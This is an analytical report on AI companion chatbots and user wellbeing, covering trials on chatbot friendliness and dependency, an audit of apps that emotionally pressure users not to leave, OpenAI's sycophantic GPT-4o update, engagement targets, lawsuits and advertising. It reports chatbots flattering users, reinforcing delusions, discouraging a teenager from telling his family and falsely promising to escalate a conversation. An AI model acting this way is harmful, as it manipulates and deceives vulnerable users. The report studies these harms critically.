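Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, some of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, changed the chatbot's manner more precisely. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1, a general-purpose Meta model, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour. They could make the model warmer or colder in small steps by adding or subtracting this pattern while it ran, without rewriting its instructions. They produced five versions, from very formal to very friendly.

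In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. These are the differences between the friendly and the formal versions in the main trial:

| Outcome | Friendly versions compared with formal ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
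| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful it was | No detectable difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +6 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No detectable difference |
| Loneliness and social connection after four weeks | No detectable difference |

People found the friendly versions less appealing as they used them, but came to like the formal ones more. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month in both groups, and grew faster with the friendly versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", as happens in addiction. The models of impulsive social media use are based on a similar distinction between what draws people in and what they value.

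The null results for health are informative because the trial was large. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which rules out even a modest average benefit or harm from the friendlier manner over four weeks. A few vulnerable people could still have been seriously harmed.

About 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less but miss it more. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a friendly version instead of a formal one. Kirk and colleagues call it a signal of dependency forming, but it is based on weekly ratings and is not a diagnosis. When offered the chance at the end, about 44% of participants took extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, but the rate was no higher on average for the friendly versions than for the formal ones. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes.

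A moderately friendly version was more popular than the friendliest one and produced the most attachment. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less friendly than that version. A company that compared versions after one conversation would overestimate how much users would like a friendly one a month later. It would probably still choose the friendly version, because a four-point advantage remained after 20 sessions. Since the researchers fixed the number of sessions, the trial could not show whether friendliness makes people use a chatbot more.

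After a month, people who discussed their feelings with the chatbot had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, so discussing politics may have helped a little and discussing feelings may have had no effect.

Chatbots can still make people feel better for a while. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial were in a better mood right after talking to a friendly version, although this effect shrank over the month. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and on four of the seven days they were significantly less lonely than a comparison group. The comparison group also became less lonely during the week, perhaps because daily questions from researchers felt like attention.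 The analysis covered only people who completed all seven days, so it may have missed some who stopped because the chatbot did not help. Even if a chatbot relieves loneliness for an evening, the person may be no less lonely a month later.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined six companion apps for tactics to stop people from leaving, which the trials with ChatGPT and Llama did not test. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the chatbots' replies by hand. GPT-4o sent all 1,200 goodbyes, although the abstract calls them "real".

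| App | Share of answers that tried to keep the user through emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and its result shows that a companion chatbot can respond politely when people leave. The audit doesn't establish that the other companies planned these answers. A chatbot may have learned them from romantic fiction or from the character it was playing. Training for longer conversations would also encourage such answers, but Chai, which published that method in 2023, had the lowest rate of the five.

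To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot they had designed for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a friendly farewell or one of five lines based on the apps' answers. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these lines or a plain acknowledgement, and said how likely they would be to quit such an app. The last column comes from that second experiment.

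| Answer to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hinting that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Describing how it grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaining that it did not get an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protesting that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
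| Begging the user to stay because it needs them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's headline result, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages after the hint. Conversation time rose about sixfold, adding less than a minute and a half. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it did not depend on users knowing the chatbot for long.

People stayed because the hint made them curious or because some of the other lines made them angry enough to argue. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed, and neither did guilt, even for the lines that seemed designed to cause it. Guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. Many people kept replying out of politeness. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative line, about 75% of users said again that they wanted to leave.

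De Freitas and colleagues see a risk for companies in such tactics, and this is true of the cruder ones. But the most effective tactic did not increase people's intention to quit or to warn others, so market pressure would do little to discourage it. This conclusion relies on people's reactions to an imaginary app, and the experiments tested only one goodbye per person. Users who repeatedly found that the promised "one more thing" was trivial might stop responding to it.

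The opportunity also doesn't arise in every session. Across three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23% of conversations, though more often in long ones.

### Surveys of young users

Almost all of these experiments involved adults, but chatbots are also popular with young people. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey published in November. Gallup worked with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital to question more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. About 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% to get advice, and 33% as a companion.

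Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a similar figure from a separate survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third of young people in 11 countries said they had an AI companion, and most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

Such surveys may count someone who talks to ChatGPT about a bad day as using a "companion". Kirk and colleagues found that a third of the UK adults in their main trial had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants. Findings about companion apps such as PolyBuzz or Replika therefore may not apply to most of the young people in Gallup's 33%.

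Few of these young people seem to have replaced human friends entirely. About 93% of all respondents to Gallup's survey had at least one strong in-person friendship. In most countries, people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as middling than as good or bad. But those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than those who did not.

Lonely people may be more likely to seek out AI companions, so this does not show that the companions make people lonely. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that 45% of the lonely ones and 28% of the others use an AI companion. That makes 331 users, about a third of the total, as in the survey. About 41% of users would be lonely, compared with 25% of non-users, even if the chatbots had no effect on anyone. A third factor, such as moving to a new town or having no trusted adult to talk to, could also cause both loneliness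 and chatbot use. Gallup's researchers say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active users of companion chatbots, found no significant direct link between how long users talked to the chatbots and how lonely they were. Heavier users had fewer social contacts, but they may have turned to chatbots because they already had few people to talk to.

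Asking young people whether a chatbot helps them would not show whether it does. In Gallup's survey, those who scrolled through short videos when lonely rated this about as helpful as others rated seeing a friend. Similar answers about Instagram did not match what happened when adults stopped using it. To learn how AI companions affect teenagers, researchers would have to randomly assign them to different chatbot designs, as Kirk and colleagues did with adults, and follow them for months. The study would need safeguards for any teenagers who became distressed.

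## What company records, case reports and lawsuits show about chatbots

Chatbot companies compare versions of their models on randomly chosen users, as social networks do with feeds, but they publish few of the results. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described one such comparison after an update in April 2025 went wrong. Most other evidence about how these companies weigh growth against user protection comes from journalists, former employees and plaintiffs.

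### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains each update with several reward signals, which score replies for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory and added more recent data.

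Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a hypothetical example, the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count a fifth as much as the primary signal, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.90 to 0.78. If they count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, at 1.5 to 1.3.

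Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which describes how the company chose the final version. Engineers built many candidates and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of these, a version that staff called HH stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI says that the users who tried the model liked it, but does not mention the more frequent visits.

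HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what staff call a "vibe check". The team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says only that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, the company's own specialists had doubts, but the company gave more weight to favourable numbers from users.

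OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI began releasing the model version HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

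In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But a longer A/B test might not have caught the problem. The testers had liked HH, and the complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. If most people were content to be flattered, their ratings and return visits could have stayed high for months. OpenAI also promised to block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B results look good, which addresses this risk more directly.

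Going back to the previous version, called GG and dating from late March, did not end the sycophancy either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Targets for daily use

In early 2023, OpenAI started measuring how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial, because until then staff had cared about whether demonstrations impressed people. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

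Some OpenAI employees were already worried about dependence in 2020, when the companion app Replika ran on the company's technology and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Other employees argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together. Krueger said that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

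Although OpenAI's trial with MIT linked heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness and dependence, the company did not act for months on the idea of reminding people to take breaks, according to the fuller text of the Times report at the MIT Media Lab. A reminder would have been a simple precaution while it was unclear whether heavy use caused these problems.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees who could read OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

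OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and says it tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. A target of 5% more daily users is compatible with this aim, since a company can reach it with a better coding tool as well as with a more flattering companion chatbot. The diagnosis that came with the target is troubling, because if managers blame a safer model for weak growth, their staff have a reason to make the next one less safe, regardless of the memo's instructions.

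### Later models and the retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional ideas. Researchers from Common Sense Media and Stanford compared the two that October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, the psychiatrist who directs the Stanford lab, said it still could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT lab also found a large improvement, except in how the model responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

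*Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that a user backlash against GPT-5's "muted" tone led OpenAI to bring back the earlier model for some users within 24 hours. In mid-October, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again because the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers can now choose the chatbot's personality.

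OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o, a model with a known fault, from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, the company said, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some of them were strongly attached to it and protested.

OpenAI reports further gains in newer models. It says that giving GPT-5.5 Instant summaries of relevant safety context improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. This could help with the weakness Vasan described, because warning signs may be spread over many messages. But the percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 39% relative gain could take a model from 50% safe responses to about 70%, or from 70% to 97%. The summaries also scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes about the people they described.

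### Signs of distress in users' conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations how many users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. The last column applies OpenAI's percentages to the 800 million weekly users the company had at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
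| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can appear in more than one row. Many of the people counted may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already in distress. The numbers are also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, it would produce 400,000 false alarms a week, which would account for most of the 560,000. The method could also miss people who hide their symptoms.

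The sample dates from after the release of GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the spring, when GPT-4o was at its most flattering, OpenAI was looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. There is therefore no published figure from before GPT-5 to compare with these.

OpenAI now searches for such conversations, and people read some of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of messages and cannot keep up. Sarah, who did this work, felt that she read people's diaries for a living. A reviewer who handled 100 cases a day would get through 500 in a five-day week. At that rate, it would take 2,400 reviewers to check each of the 1.2 million people in the first row once within a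 week.

To protect privacy, OpenAI plans to rely on automated systems and pass only serious misuse and critical risks to a "small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". There is a reason to keep this team small, since someone who confides in a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may stop doing so if strangers are likely to read the conversation. But limiting how many conversations people read doesn't justify delays in reading the urgent ones.

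Parents of teenagers depend on the same process. They can't see a child's conversations by default, but OpenAI (2025) said it might notify them if its system and trained reviewers detected possible signs of serious self-harm. A year later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that these alerts had not worked. An alert can fail because the software misses the signs, or because a reviewer dismisses them or responds too slowly, and each failure needs a different remedy.

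Threats to other people raise a similar problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that, months before a deadly school shooting, an automated system flagged a user who had described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to call the police. Managers decided against it because the messages did not show a "credible and imminent risk", and OpenAI blocked the account instead. The company made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many involved real danger.

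### Meta's rules on chatbots and children

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of a document of more than 200 pages in which Meta told staff and contractors what its chatbots were allowed to say. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but forbade it to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document.

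Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. Reviewers were less likely to overlook these passages than other lines in so long a document, because they were worked examples of permitted replies on a subject that lawyers would be expected to check. The document shows what Meta's written rules tolerated, but not how often its chatbots flirted with children.

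The evidence that growth influenced the rules is weaker. Two people told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers for introducing chatbot companions too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the companions boring. Neither linked Zuckerberg's complaint to the passage about children. In January 2026, Meta announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls.

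### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's replies as protected speech.

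In October 2025, Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November, and would limit them to two hours a day until then. This went much further than a warning or a reminder, because it removed the product's main feature for those users. It also put less of the company's business at risk than it might seem, since the chief executive said that fewer than 10% of users had reported being under 18. Some teenagers probably lied about their age, though, and could go on doing so unless the company checked.

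Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, and no jury heard the evidence. That same month, Kentucky sued Character.AI, accusing it of putting profit ahead of children's safety. The restriction does not resolve the state's case, because the case covers earlier years.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

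Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later talked to it about suicide. He died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four over suicides and three over delusions or breakdowns. In December the estate of a Connecticut woman sued, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the paranoid beliefs of the son who killed her.

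Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released the HH update, so it can't have contributed to his death. His parents' complaint concerns the earlier versions of GPT-4o, including the March version, which Altman also considered too sycophantic.

Florida sued on 1 June 2026 under its consumer protection law and for public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also seeks to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production. The state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief", so it still has to find proof of those allegations.

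On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All eight accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safer than it was, and Arizona also challenges the chatbot's design, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. No court has yet ruled on whether the claims are true.

The main complaints overlap, and some have much better support than others:

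| Complaint | What plaintiffs allege | What is documented | What OpenAI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm | ChatGPT validated everything Adam said and became his closest confidant | It sometimes suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family | The family quoted selected parts of his chats, and ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times |
| Prolonging use | OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and keep people talking, including children | OpenAI trained on users' ratings, launched a version that people returned to more often, and set a target for daily users | Return visits show that ChatGPT is useful, and launching the April update was a mistake |
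| Using memory to deepen attachment | Remembering personal details draws users further in and simulates a real relationship | OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases | It has no evidence that memory does so broadly |
| Misleading people about safety | Marketing told families that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers | OpenAI acknowledged that safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations | It has safeguards and keeps strengthening them |

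The first row is the hardest for outsiders to judge because, PolitiFact reports, OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts of Adam's conversations under seal. Both sides could be quoting them accurately. More than 100 suggestions to seek help would be relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable care, but they would not make up for a reply that told him to keep his plans secret.

The documents in the second row are the strongest, though they prove less than the plaintiffs claim. They show that usage influenced which version OpenAI released, but no published document shows that OpenAI set out to make children dependent.

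More records may emerge from investigations. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed the company as it prepared to go public. New York requested records on engagement and retention. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission had already ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with chatbot companions. Test results comparing retention with signs of distress would be more informative than either side's account of the company's motives.

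### What case reports can and cannot show

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto and one of the November plaintiffs, spent nearly a month believing that he had made a discovery that the world's fate depended on. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT and found that it encouraged the delusion throughout. When Brooks finally asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it falsely told him that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so the means to detect the problem existed.

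A complete transcript like this is good evidence of how harm can happen, because a reader can check whether the user or the chatbot introduced an idea and what followed when the user expressed doubt. Similar accounts from unconnected people make a coincidence less likely. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports on other ChatGPT users with delusions. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026) begins with Jim, a 51-year-old British sign-maker who became convinced that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was alive. If his account is right, the problem is not limited to one company's model.

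Such reports cannot show how common the harm is. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Reporters hear from people whose conversations went badly, and seldom from those who came to no harm. They also miss people who never connected a breakdown with a chatbot, or whose families never saw the messages.

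The number of deaths is also hard to interpret. Around nine people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. If it caused or prevented 500 deaths, the total would change by less than 1%.

A case report also cannot show what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. OpenAI says that Adam Raine had risk factors for self-harm, including suicidal thoughts, for years before he died. That makes it harder to know whether he would have survived without the chatbot. Its replies could still have harmed him, because a bad reply may most affect someone already at risk. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking, so a company with hundreds of millions of users should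 expect many of its users to be prone to it.

OpenAI could compare two versions of a model by counting signs of distress among users in its A/B tests. Suppose 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week with the old version, and 0.105% do with the new one. A test with about 110,000 users in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. OpenAI was not yet looking for such signs when it tested HH.

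## Which protections have been tried for chatbots, and how well the social media comparison holds

Zoë Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how the company built and priced its models. She resigned on 9 February 2026, the day OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT, and explained why in a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). In the essay, which DT Next reprinted in full, she recalls that Facebook once promised users control of their data and a vote on policy changes. She argues that Facebook gradually dropped those commitments because advertising rewarded engagement above all else. Her comparison depends on how closely the two businesses resemble each other, and they differ in some important ways.

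### Whether a longer conversation pays

An extra minute on Instagram costs Meta very little and lets it show more adverts. An extra message to a chatbot uses computing power that the company has to pay for:

profit from a subscriber = monthly fee − messages × cost per message

profit from a free user = messages × (advertising revenue per message − cost per message)

Suppose a reply costs half a cent. ChatGPT's cheapest paid plan, Go, costs $8 a month in the US. The other figures here are invented.

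| Type of user | Monthly profit at 300 messages | Monthly profit at 600 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $8, sees no adverts | $6.50 | $5.00 |
| Free, sees no adverts | −$1.50 | −$3.00 |
| Free, adverts earn 0.3 cents per message | −$0.60 | −$1.20 |
| Free, adverts earn 0.8 cents per message | $0.90 | $1.80 |

The company gains from longer conversations only in the last row. OpenAI's offer to free users is consistent with this. They can turn adverts off if they accept fewer free messages a day (OpenAI, *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT*, 2026).

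OpenAI also argues that subscriptions align its goals with its users', because people who get real help will keep paying. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. This argument is convincing for someone who wants a blood test explained. If another chatbot can do that in two messages instead of ten, the user can switch without needing their friends to switch too, which they would need if they left Instagram. The argument is less convincing for someone who comes for company, because the conversation itself is what they want. OpenAI also earns the same subscription fee from a customer who renews because they are dependent as from one who renews because they are satisfied.

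The cost argument weakens further when investors reward growth, since a company may accept losses on heavy users to gain a larger audience. Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* reports that OpenAI has been losing billions of dollars a quarter. The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026) links the company's advertising growth to a possible share listing. A former employee quoted in Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* said that competition with Google and Anthropic left OpenAI with "less of a luxury to slow down". The "Code Orange" memo and its target for daily users show the same pressure inside the company.

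Critics also point to users' attachment to chatbots, which a feed of other people's posts can't create in the same way. There is better evidence that a friendly tone creates attachment than that memory does. Kirk and colleagues found that friendlier versions of a chatbot made people sadder when conversations ended, but that letting it remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. Memory could still make a chatbot harder to leave, because a competing chatbot would not have the user's history.

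### Advertising in ChatGPT

Tangermann notes that Sam Altman once called advertising a "last resort". By 21 October 2026, ChatGPT adverts were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. 凤凰网 reported that day in *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026) that the adverts appear only on the Free and Go plans.

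OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced in August that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion. The finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $2 billion rate is about 6% of the $35 billion that OpenAI expects to earn in 2026, whereas Meta gets nearly all its revenue from adverts. It equals about $1.70 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with roughly $66 for each of Meta's daily users. OpenAI therefore depends on advertising far less than Meta does, though it has a great deal of room to grow. *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (Battelle, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's situation differs from that of the two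 earlier companies, but that it hopes to repeat their success.

Before the launch, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that adverts would not influence answers, that it would label them and keep them separate from answers, and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also said it would not show adverts to users who say they are, or whom it predicts to be, under 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the system that selects adverts runs separately from the one that writes replies, although a language model reads the conversation to nominate suitable adverts. This separation keeps advertisers from influencing a particular answer, but it would not stop OpenAI from training the answering model to write replies that bring people back.

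The current rules in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), which date from 20 November, bar adverts from conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, grief, loneliness, relationship distress or serious financial hardship. This differs from social media because OpenAI earns no advertising revenue from the conversations in which someone is most attached, and still has to pay for the replies. But the rule applies to individual conversations, so a lonely user who returns every day may still see adverts once the subject turns to dinner. It also depends on how well the software recognises loneliness.

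Hitzig expected the first adverts to follow the principles but worried about later ones, and OpenAI's later rules partly support her concern. In January, OpenAI said adverts could not appear near topics "like health, mental health or politics". The November rules are narrower on health, excluding only conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user or someone close to them. They also let approved US advertisers promote hospitals, supplements and minimally invasive cosmetic procedures. However, they explicitly exclude emotional dependence, a protection the January announcement did not spell out.

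Chatbot adverts are also becoming more conversational. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* warned that adverts could become part of a chatbot's answer, citing a remark by the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo that users might soon ask an advert questions. In September OpenAI began testing adverts that people can click to talk to an agent sponsored by a business (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). ChatGPT's own answer stays independent, but the sponsored agent is a persuasive chatbot acting for the seller.

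OpenAI reported in March that adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. It gave no numbers, and the pilot was less than seven weeks old. People may also ignore an advert without dismissing it.

Hitzig accepts that adverts can pay for free access, but suggests other ways to fund it or to limit the danger. Businesses that use AI for valuable work could pay a surcharge to fund free users. Replacing advert revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year would mean raising about 6% more from OpenAI's other customers, though some might leave for a competitor. She also proposes a board, including user representatives, with binding authority over the use of conversations for advertising, or a trust that holds the data and has a legal duty to users. Either would make it harder for OpenAI to rewrite its own rules.

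### Who is responsible for the words

The law treats chatbots differently from feeds because Section 230 covers what other people post, whereas OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's answers. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said they do not think it covers what chatbots generate. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023.

The Los Angeles jurors had to judge Instagram's design while ignoring the posts. A jury in a chatbot case could read the chatbot's reply and ask whether a careful company would have let its product send it. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the reply caused the harm. Companies can argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, or that Section 230 applies when the chatbot merely repeats a web page. Megan Garcia's settlement with Character.AI ended her case before an appeals court could rule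 on the free speech argument.

If courts hold chatbot companies responsible for their models' output, those companies will have a stronger financial reason to protect users than social networks had for most of their history.

### What companies have tried

OpenAI's advertising principles include the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI also tracks return visits and has set a target for daily users, so it can keep this promise and still pursue engagement. In Chai's experiment, a rule against optimising for time would still have allowed a version that raised retention far more than conversation length. Outsiders could check such a policy only if they knew which signals a company trains on and which results it uses to decide what to launch.

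OpenAI added *break reminders* to ChatGPT on 4 August 2025. During a long session, users see a message suggesting that it may be a good time for a break, with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI gave no figures on the reminders' effect when it announced them. The closest evidence is from TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which barely reduced use. A reminder may help the few users who want to stop and haven't noticed the time. It can't do much if the chatbot's replies encourage them to stay, as some companion apps' replies do when users say goodbye.

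Protections for teenagers depend on accurate age prediction. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the software recognises 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers. It will flag 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of the users given the restricted version will be adults, and ten teenagers will get the adult version. Lowering the threshold for flagging a user catches more teenagers but also misclassifies more adults, which annoys them and may force them to prove their age. A company worried about losing adult customers has a reason to set the threshold too high.

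Parental controls work only if a parent knows about the account and uses the settings. The reported failure of OpenAI's alerts to parents and Meta's survey on supervision do not fairly test what well-designed controls could do, but they give little reason to rely on parents.

The strictest protection so far is to remove companion chat for minors, as Character.AI did in November 2025 and Meta did with its AI characters in early 2026. This prevents those conversations, provided the company knows which users are minors. Whether teenagers are better off depends on what they use instead. In Australia, children's daily use of messaging apps rose after the ban on social media accounts. A teenager who loses a companion app can ask a general assistant to play the same character.

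A different approach is to change what counts as success. OpenAI says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that since the failed GPT-4o update it has been improving how it measures long-term usefulness. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering replies highly, which is a good reason to measure usefulness over a longer period. A company could ask users to rate advice again a week later, when they have seen how it turned out.

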